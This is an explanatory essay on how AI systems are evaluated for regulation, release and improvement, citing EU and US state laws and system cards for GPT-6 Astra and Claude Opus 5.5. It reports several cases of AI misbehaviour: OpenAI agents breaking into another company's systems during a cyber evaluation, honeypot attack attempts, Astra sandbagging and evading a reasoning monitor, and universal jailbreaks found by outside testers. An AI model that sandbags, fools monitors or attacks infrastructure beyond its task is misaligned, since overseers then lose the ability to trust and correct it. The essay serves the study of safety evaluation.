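In September 2026 California adopted a voluntary system of outside checks on AI. A press release from the California State Senate describes SB 813 as a flexible framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems and models. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it along with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since no developer has to use a verification organisation, a regulator cannot treat a missing assessment as a breach.

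| Law | Prescribes a test? | Requires a report on tests? | Requires an outside audit of the developer's policy? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Requires testing but leaves the choice of test open | Yes, with details in the Code | No annual audit | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |
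| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes, every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | No | No, but offers voluntary assessments | 1 January 2027 |

Congress may yet change the American entries in this table. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A bill called the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since proposed that federal law override only weaker state laws. Under Illinois's SB 315, developers could comply with a designated federal rule instead, but only if that rule required independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. For now, the federal government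 has only a White House accord with six technology companies. The accord includes external audits, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as voluntary and nonbinding.

### How much testing a regulator may demand

The AI Act requires evaluations but doesn't specify which ones, so the Commission needs some way to decide how much testing is enough. The EU law principle of proportionality limits its choice. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* traces this principle to Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which says that EU action may go no further than the aims of the Treaties require. Because the principle binds the regulator, a developer can use it to resist a demand for testing.

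Mougan and colleagues turn the legal principle into a test for evaluations. A required evaluation must be suitable, meaning it assesses the risk with at least a minimum level of effectiveness. It must be necessary, meaning no other evaluation would be at least as effective and less burdensome. It must also be balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Courts leave regulators some discretion over these judgements when the technical questions are complex. Many of the paper's authors work for the AI Office or the European Commission's research centre, but the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says the paper does not represent the AI Office's views.

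In their case study, a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Suppose the Commission wants a developer to run CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and exploit many varied flaws in a controlled environment.

To show that CyberGym is suitable, the Commission would need evidence on four points. The first is that the tasks are realistic, which requires comparing the test environment with real code and real attacks, including the noise and missing information that attackers face. The second is that the tasks are sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences between models. They reveal little about those differences if every recent model solves nearly all of them or none, and a benchmark that separated the models of 2025 may not separate those of 2026. The third is that the evaluation is specific to the risk, which requires a written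 account of how success on the tasks could lead to an attack. The 400-request test would fail on this point because it measures refusals, not the ability to find flaws. The fourth is that the evaluation is rigorous, which repeated runs and checks on the scoring would help to establish.

Showing that a test is necessary requires comparing it with the alternatives, and the case study considers two. HonestCyberEval points the model to short stretches of code in which researchers have planted flaws, and it is cheap to set up and run. BountyBench imitates the working conditions of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but testers have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive of the three. The Commission would therefore need results from the competing tests, ideally on the same model, and a record of the staff hours, computing time and access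 to sensitive components each required. If the Commission could learn as much about the risk from a run of BountyBench as from the proposed run of CyberGym, at half the cost, European law would rule out demanding CyberGym.

These comparisons are rarely clear-cut, because one evaluation may be more realistic and another statistically stronger. Mougan and colleagues conclude that each of the three methods can provide information that the other two cannot at a lower burden, so some versions of each pass the necessity test. Economists call such a set of options a Pareto frontier, on which getting more information means accepting more burden. When the evidence doesn't show which evaluation is better, the regulator has to judge which kind of information matters more for the risk in question.

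In the balancing step, the Commission decides whether the extra information from CyberGym is worth the extra burden for this model and this developer. It needs a current estimate of the risk and needs to know how confident it can be in that estimate. If there is no estimate for the model, the Commission could start from the training data or the planned scale of release. It also needs to know the company's size and resources, how the company will distribute the model, and how far the company caused its own difficulties. For example, a developer that left three days for testing before its launch would have a weak complaint against a two-week test.

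How a developer plans to distribute a model can be a reason to test it more. The developer of an open-weight model releases the trained model itself, so others can download and run it. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices fail to account for the distinct risks of such models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one satisfied all four of the evaluation approaches they propose, while most satisfied none.

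Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that take few resources. The Commission could first require HonestCyberEval. If the model clearly fails even with the flawed code in front of it, and the testers have made a serious effort to elicit its capabilities, it is unlikely to succeed against real software and testing can stop. Success would be only weak evidence of danger, but it would justify running BountyBench and then perhaps CyberGym. The EU's precautionary principle gives regulators a strong reason to continue until they are reasonably confident about the risk.

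The case study describes the three methods but gives no costs or scores, so it illustrates the argument without settling it for any model. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers who develop evaluations to publish evidence on effectiveness and burden. For now, AI developers hold much of the evidence on burden, since they know what a test costs them, and they have an interest in a high estimate. A regulator who wants to rely on the necessity test will need to see the developers' financial accounts as well as their transcripts.

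The American states handle balancing more crudely, by setting thresholds in advance. A developer with revenue of $499 million avoids the heaviest duties, which apply to one with $501 million, even if their models are equally dangerous. The advantage is that everybody knows beforehand who has to do what, which is less clear when proportionality is judged case by case.

### Whether evaluations deserve the authority of standards

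Proportionality limits the burden of an evaluation, but people also need a reason to accept its result. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations borrow their authority from technical standards, documents such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in which experts set down an agreed way of doing something. ISO earns trust partly through its rules for voting, balancing the groups represented and dealing with opposing views.

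In other fields, people usually agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs say that with AI, the evaluation comes first and replaces the standard. A company designs a test and publishes the score, and people trust the product as if it had met an agreed standard. New benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement about which suits which purpose, so a company can choose the ones on which it scores well. Decisions about whose safety matters, or which harms count, then look like technical details and fall to AI specialists, who may know little about child protection or elections.

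Abdu and Jacobs quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI is in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and called for public money for measurement research. They read his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei wants the research so that a testing and auditing regime will work, and a reader could as easily take it as an argument for preparing one.

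The state laws give the objection more support. New York and Illinois both require a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. Illinois also expects audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditors have such standards for checking records and internal controls. If no agreed standard exists for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a developer can choose its own benchmarks for that part of its framework and still appear to have followed a consensus.

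An auditor doesn't need a consensus about what AI safety means to make a narrow compliance finding, such as that a developer skipped a test it had promised or that its published summary contradicts its transcripts. The authority for the finding comes from law passed by elected legislators. In Europe, independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Rivals, researchers and campaigners can use the records behind a finding to challenge it, which they could not do if the only evidence were a developer's private tests. Regulators who waited for a full set of consensus standards would have to rely on those private tests in the meantime.

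Abdu and Jacobs concede much of this. They write that "governance by evaluation is not the problem". They also acknowledge that companies have used standards for marketing and had outsized influence over the bodies that write them. Since about the 1980s, they add, small groups of firms have set standards without consulting more widely. Comparing today's AI evaluations with an ideal standards body would therefore be unfair.

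The reply is more convincing on whether a developer kept its promises than on whether those promises were adequate. A legislature that requires a framework has decided that the company must have a policy, but not that these 400 requests are the right ones or that 90 per cent is an acceptable score. The objection applies most strongly to the Illinois audit, because a favourable report can lend the state's authority to a policy that the company wrote. It applies less to the European arrangement, since the Commission can question the choice of test and run another.

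Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and they want people who know the harms and people affected by AI systems to help write both. They doubt that this would remove the politics, but it would at least let people raise disagreements while there is still time to change the test. In the example, security professionals and victims of fraud could comment on the list of requests and the pass mark before the developer ran anything. Without such consultation, an honest compliance report would state who wrote the rule as well as that the developer followed it.

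## Evaluating whether a system is good enough to release

The release committee receives the same 360 refusals as the regulator, a week before the planned launch. A clean compliance report would show that the testers followed the agreed procedure, but the committee still has to decide whether to release the model to customers.

Deciding whether to release an AI system involves judging both its merit and its worth. Judging its worth means asking whether its benefits justify its risks to the people it affects, many of whom will never use it.

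Evaluators cannot judge even a system's merit from a score alone, because the score can depend on how they count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the flagship model released that September, includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. OpenAI treats 80 per cent, the experts' consensus score, as a warning level. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90 per cent, above the warning level.

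Whether a model is worth releasing depends on facts the test doesn't measure. Suppose two models each refuse 360 of the 400 requests. Hospitals use one to find flaws in their networks before criminals do, while people mostly use the other to write birthday poems. The 40 harmful answers are easier to justify for the hospitals' model, and easier still if criminals could have found the same code with a search engine. But the patients who benefit may not be the people criminals rob, and we can't tell from the refusal rate how to weigh one group against the other.

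Elected politicians usually make that judgement about a public programme when they set its budget. An AI developer's managers usually make it about their own model, although they profit from the release and bear little of the harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

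Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the provisions of OpenAI's policy by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found that the policy requests evaluations of a few risks and demands none, and that the chief executive can decide without the advisory group. Few written policies would meet their standard, since they reserve "demand" for something nobody can work around, but their point about who decides doesn't depend on it. A developer knows more than anyone about its model's merit, but this gives it no special authority to decide what risks strangers should bear. A customer can't decide that for them either, since a bank, for example, can judge whether a model is worth buying but not whether its release is fair to the victims of phishing.

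### The steps from a test to a release

To conclude from a test score that the model is safe enough to release, the committee has to accept four premises: the tasks represent the risk, elicitation was adequate, behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use, and the safeguards will hold. If its members were 90 per cent confident of each premise, and the premises were independent, they could be only about 66 per cent confident that all four were true.

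How well the tasks represent the risk depends partly on sampling. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model that answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. That result may not carry over to real attacks, because attackers don't choose their problems from the set. The gap between test and threat is wider in biology, because a realistic test could itself be dangerous. In one of Astra's tests, the model had to predict how well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI concedes that this task is less relevant to a threat than the design work it stands in for. The company also relied on judgement to set a provisional warning level, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

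Elicitation is adequate for judging misuse if the testers get at least as much out of the model as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because a developer can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, such as the ability to train the model further or a version that never learned to refuse. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. Testers can also be too passive to show how far a skilled and persistent user would get, which is what matters for a release decision. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic counted failures that a competent user would have prevented, including one in which the model sat idle for eight hours during a 24-hour study.

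A model's behaviour is harder to extrapolate from tests than its ability. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests, which gave a model a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a honeypot, and six days after Astra's launch OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

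OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's refusals, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent would face further defences, such as classifiers, which are programs that detect signs of misuse. If a classifier caught nine in ten of them, fewer than 1 per cent of the original requests would get through. But more would get through if the classifier did worse on requests that had already got past the model, and a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. The committee therefore needs a test of the whole system as well as the score for each layer.

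### Why success proves more than failure

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that fails to break into a test computer might succeed with different prompts or tools. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a better harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A committee that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

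Testers' failure to find a dangerous capability is still evidence that the model lacks it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find the capability if it existed. Suppose the committee starts out thinking it equally likely that the model does or doesn't have a dangerous skill. If the testers would find an existing skill 80 per cent of the time, their failure to find it reduces the probability to about 17 per cent. If they would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell how close the testers have come to the model's best performance, so the committee can only guess at their chance of success, even if it knows how many hours they worked.

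To assess misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that human attackers could find. A model acting on its own against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no human had drawn out, or might deliberately do badly in the test, which is called sandbagging. To find out whether it could detect sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence that it can deceive testers, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging, which weakens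 any argument for release that depends on a low score in such a test.

Evaluators need to check successes too. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra scored 100 per cent. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different flaw published in 2024 and used that to break in. The result still sets a lower bound on what Astra can do against that version of V8, but it is poor evidence that the model could exploit a flaw it had never seen. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

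### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical". It does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, it requires such safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

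On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model to do so.

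The evidence included benchmarks, but the attacks on real software matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, standard tools and a goal. They could supervise it for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

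Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI had to judge whether these results amounted to "many" hardened critical systems. It gave more weight to the successes than to Irregular's failures, which is sound because an attack that works on one target still works when an attack on another fails. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have emphasized the failures instead.

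The judgement that allowed the release is harder for outsiders to assess. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, drawing on an internal report that the system card only summarises. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that can stop a task. It warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. The Critical label therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. *Path to Astra* gives figures for exploits and refusals but no estimate of how much defenders would gain, so readers cannot check the judgement that the release was worthwhile.

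### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic (2026) explains why it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 as a CB-1 model in a summary on its Transparency Hub.

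The company found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having the CB-1 ability, and treated it the same way. It did not find that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1. In discussing one of those earlier models, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says that nobody can be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold. Acting as though the model had passed is a sensible response to that doubt, but it means the label reflects a policy of caution as well as a measurement.

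Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations on novel weapons. Experts who probed the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on paper abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses would prevent it from substituting for scarce human experts, and concluded that the model was below CB-2.

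That conclusion depends on the model's failures, so it needs more support than OpenAI's classification of Astra, which depended on successes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, raised this about the previous model, Mythos 5.1. It found that most of the case for placing that model below CB-2 rested on poor performance in sessions with human testers. A capable team might also work around some of the weaknesses, for instance by reading the papers in full and checking the model's claims. Anthropic could fairly reply that the model would then be assisting experts rather than replacing them, but a team with that help might still be more dangerous than one without it.

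Anthropic gives a clearer margin for the threshold on automating AI research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on a test built from engineering problems that the company's staff had solved. Anthropic would expect a model able to replace its researchers to score 85 per cent, so better elicitation would have to add about 29 points to change the conclusion. The summary includes no such figure for novel weapons, so readers cannot tell how close that judgement was.

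Anthropic's safeguards partly allow for the possibility that it was wrong to place Opus 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold. It released the model with filters meant to block help with known weapons, and also restricted biology research that could be used for good or harm. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 without this broader restriction. A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can thus add safeguards before settling the question.

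### Evidence for people who deploy a system

A hospital manager choosing an AI system for the helpdesk would learn little from either decision. She needs to know whether it will save her staff time, whether the nurse will get her password reset, and who will correct the mistakes. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "decision-maker's dilemma" for this problem, in which leaders have to interpret abstract scores for their own organisations without good evidence of where the risk and value lie. If a supplier reports that 11 per cent of answers were false, the manager needs to know which questions were included, who asked them and under what conditions.

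Developers' benchmarks leave this out partly on purpose. A developer comparing two versions of a model wants to give both the same prompts, so that any difference in scores comes from the model. Real users phrase questions differently, invent workarounds, and sometimes trust wrong answers or ignore right ones. Waters calls this variability "user entropy". Developers treat it as noise when benchmarking, but it can determine whether a deployment succeeds.

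Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence. Benchmarks provide abstract knowledge of what a model can do. Pilots, audits and incident reports provide contextual knowledge of what happened in a particular place. Systematic knowledge comes from observing many sites over time. They cite a workplace study in which benchmark scores might have led managers to expect higher productivity, but observation showed that employees had taken on more tasks and that their work had become more intense and fragmented. Only similar observations across many organisations could show whether this is the usual result.

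The proposed Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would have a "testing sandbox" where large panels of remote participants do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report how they used, adapted or abandoned the tools. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. Sponsoring organisations would share the cost, so none would have to build its own tests or expose its private data.

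FRAME would come closer than any refusal rate to measuring a system's worth, because it covers who benefits from the system and who takes on new risks. But Schwartz and Waters are still developing the infrastructure they describe, and the design has limits. Paid participants doing a substitute task at home don't work under the same conditions as a nurse at the end of a night shift, and the panels would not include people who never use the system but are harmed by its use. Since FRAME is meant to test commercial systems, much of its evidence would arrive after the developer had decided to release them. It would therefore help the hospital more than the release committee, unless the committee were willing to begin with a limited release and wait for the results.

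### When the developer can change the commitment

Suppose the developer in the example promised to delay any model that refused fewer than 92 per cent of the requests. After the model scores 90 per cent, the developer rewrites the promise to say that it will consider the score alongside other evidence. The measurement is as good as before, but outsiders can no longer tell from the score what the developer will do.

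Anthropic made a broadly similar change in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of online notes on the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version, the policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that a model either passes or doesn't, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which it says consider both what its models can do and the measures in place to reduce risk.

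There is a good case for the change, because a sharp threshold is of little use when nobody can say with confidence whether a model has crossed it, and an overall assessment can include evidence that a capability threshold would miss. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. But an overall assessment also gives the developer more discretion. Critics can accuse a developer of breaking its word if it promised to act at a stated threshold and didn't, but it is much harder for them to show that it weighed the evidence wrongly.

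The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3, the test is instead whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Yet its system card *Claude Fable 5* judged a related model, Mythos 5, to be below CB-2, while warning that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader could argue that such a model met the older description. Anthropic may have meant the same thing by both wordings, but outsiders cannot simply compare a finding of "not CB-2" from before the change with one from after it.

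A commitment can also depend on what competitors do. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework gives its chief executive more discretion to release dangerous capabilities if other developers have already done so. The same test result could then delay a model one month but not the next. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the threshold's wording before testing begins and, if they change it later, reporting the result under both versions.

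## Evaluating to improve a system

The safety team can still change the model, so it is more interested in the 40 harmful answers than in the 360 refusals. The team tests the model during development, sorts the failures, looks for a cause, changes something and tests again.

### From 40 failures to a fix

Suppose the engineers read all 40 transcripts and sort them by the wording of the request. Eighteen requests presented the attack as part of a story, 12 were in languages other than English, and 10 were blunt requests in English. The engineers can't interpret these counts without knowing how many requests of each kind the test contained. If it had 30 stories, 50 requests in other languages and 320 blunt ones, the model answered 60 per cent of the stories, 24 per cent of the requests in other languages and about 3 per cent of the blunt ones, so stories are the obvious place to start. Developers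 can partly automate this sorting. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "abstractive red-teaming", a search for categories of requests that reliably make a model depart from its intended character.

Once the engineers have found a pattern, they need to find its cause. They remove the fiction from the 18 story requests and send them again. If the model now refuses 17 of them, the fiction probably made the difference, but the engineers still have to find out why. The safety training may have included few harmful requests in fictional form, which they can check by searching the data. Or later training in creative writing may have taught the model to go along with any plot, which they can check by testing a copy saved before that stage.

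The remedy depends on the cause. If training examples were missing, the team adds harmful requests disguised as fiction, paired with refusals, along with harmless heist stories that the model should write. If the creative-writing stage undid earlier training, the team can mix safety examples into that stage. Alternatively, it can leave the model unchanged and add a classifier that blocks working attack code, whatever story surrounds it.

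Repeating the 18 requests is not enough to test the fix, because the model may have learned to refuse only those 18. The team therefore writes new stories, reruns the 360 requests that the model used to refuse, and adds harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes similar checks on GPT-6 Astra. The company retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods (regression testing) and reported progress on both unsafe answers and needless refusals. If the model in the example now refuses to help with a crime novel, the engineers need to tune it further. But each round of tuning on the same requests makes the score on them less trustworthy.

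### Quick checks and automated researchers

Mark, Henry and Julnes described three models of improvement: a quick assessment of merit, a mechanic's diagnosis of a fault, and a comparison with best practice. In a quick assessment, staff find out whether the programme is doing well enough and work out for themselves what to change. A safety team works this way if it runs the 400 requests on every new version and keeps the changes that raise the refusal rate, without needing to know why they helped.

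In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this kind of trial and error. They chose ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves contrary to what its developers want. These included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already built an agent, described in *A3* (2026), that reduced sycophancy and political bias.

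For each failure, Chen and colleagues set five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on a small open-weight model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing its results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this until their scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours.

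Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If the model in the running example raised its refusal rate from 90 to 96 per cent, it would close 60 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. They also disqualified any method that significantly lowered performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

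For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. But when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. A safety team with a single set of 400 requests runs the same risk.

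Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 per cent.

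The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored methods. Because the scores were noisy, the highest was partly due to luck. The result may therefore reflect the value of repeated attempts as much as the agents' skill, although agents can make repeated attempts cheaply. At the study's rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, excluding processors, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

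Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in another comparison. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents in both groups could revise their methods, and the two groups reached similar scores, so starting from a human idea gave no measurable advantage.

The study's first version had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is more accurate, because the agents can only work on a failure that somebody has already noticed and learned to measure. In the running example, the agents might well have found a way to make the model refuse story requests, but only if somebody had first put stories in the test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and warn that the methods may have damaged abilities they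 did not measure.

### Diagnosing a fault

Britain's AI Security Institute helped OpenAI find weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, before its release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 by attacking prototypes. OpenAI strengthened the prototypes, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week.

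The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many harmful requests. OpenAI gave them its internal policy on biological misuse, versions of the model with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the AI model that monitored conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. The testers could look for the reason the monitor had allowed a harmful answer, while an ordinary attacker sees only that the answer got through.

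Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported in the system card published with the product in July 2025 that it had patched all seven, but it still planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The collaboration continued until the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining classifiers and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. Some flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so better refusal training would not have fixed them.

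OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding another universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so the company would probably have banned a real attacker before he succeeded. The institute could make this judgment because it had tested the repaired system, which does not always happen. The Decoder reports that the institute's testers later developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue kept the institute from verifying the final version.

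### Comparing with best practice

An evaluator can also compare a programme with well-regarded ones and recommend closing the gaps. For example, a reviewer might compare a developer's safety training with published recipes. Chen and colleagues cite the recipes for Tülu 3, which used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers with one marked as better, and Llama 2-Chat, which used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The reviewer might then tell a developer with a few thousand examples to collect many more.

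That advice would be good only if the large datasets made those models behave well, and some of what successful developers do may make no difference. In another part of their study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent in Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures, so the larger datasets may still have been worthwhile elsewhere. But a reviewer who recommended 300,000 examples would need a better reason than a respected team's use of them.

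A recommended practice can do harm. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when somebody adds irrelevant material to a request. Irpan and colleagues found in 2025 that it helps against sycophancy and jailbreaks, but Africa and Mani found in 2026 that it can entrench a model's bad tendencies.

Borrowing from others is safer when the team tests what it borrows. The automated researchers built 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy on the same published approach, and they measured every method they tried. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although they ran each condition only once.

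### What the safety team needs from a test

Speed matters because every change needs another test. Isha Fuletra and Suzin You interviewed organisations that build AI for health, justice and public services for *How AI evaluation works in practice* (2026). They found that teams relied on frequent signals of whether they were making progress, since firm proof of better health or livelihoods could take years. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a rough WhatsApp chatbot to its users without first optimising the model.

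The team also needs detail on individual failures. Intelehealth, which supports doctors who treat patients remotely, looks at how much the doctors edit or override the AI's diagnoses and recommendations. An edit identifies a particular mistake and often supplies the correction. OpenAI got similar detail for ChatGPT Agent from 179 submissions by 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed each one or decided on review that the content was allowed. Another 25 recorded needless refusals, which a count of successful attacks would have missed.

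Access to a system's internals lets engineers locate a fault. When a harmful answer reaches the user, the model has failed to refuse, and either the classifier failed to block the answer or the product never sent it to the classifier. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell these faults apart, and each needs a different repair.

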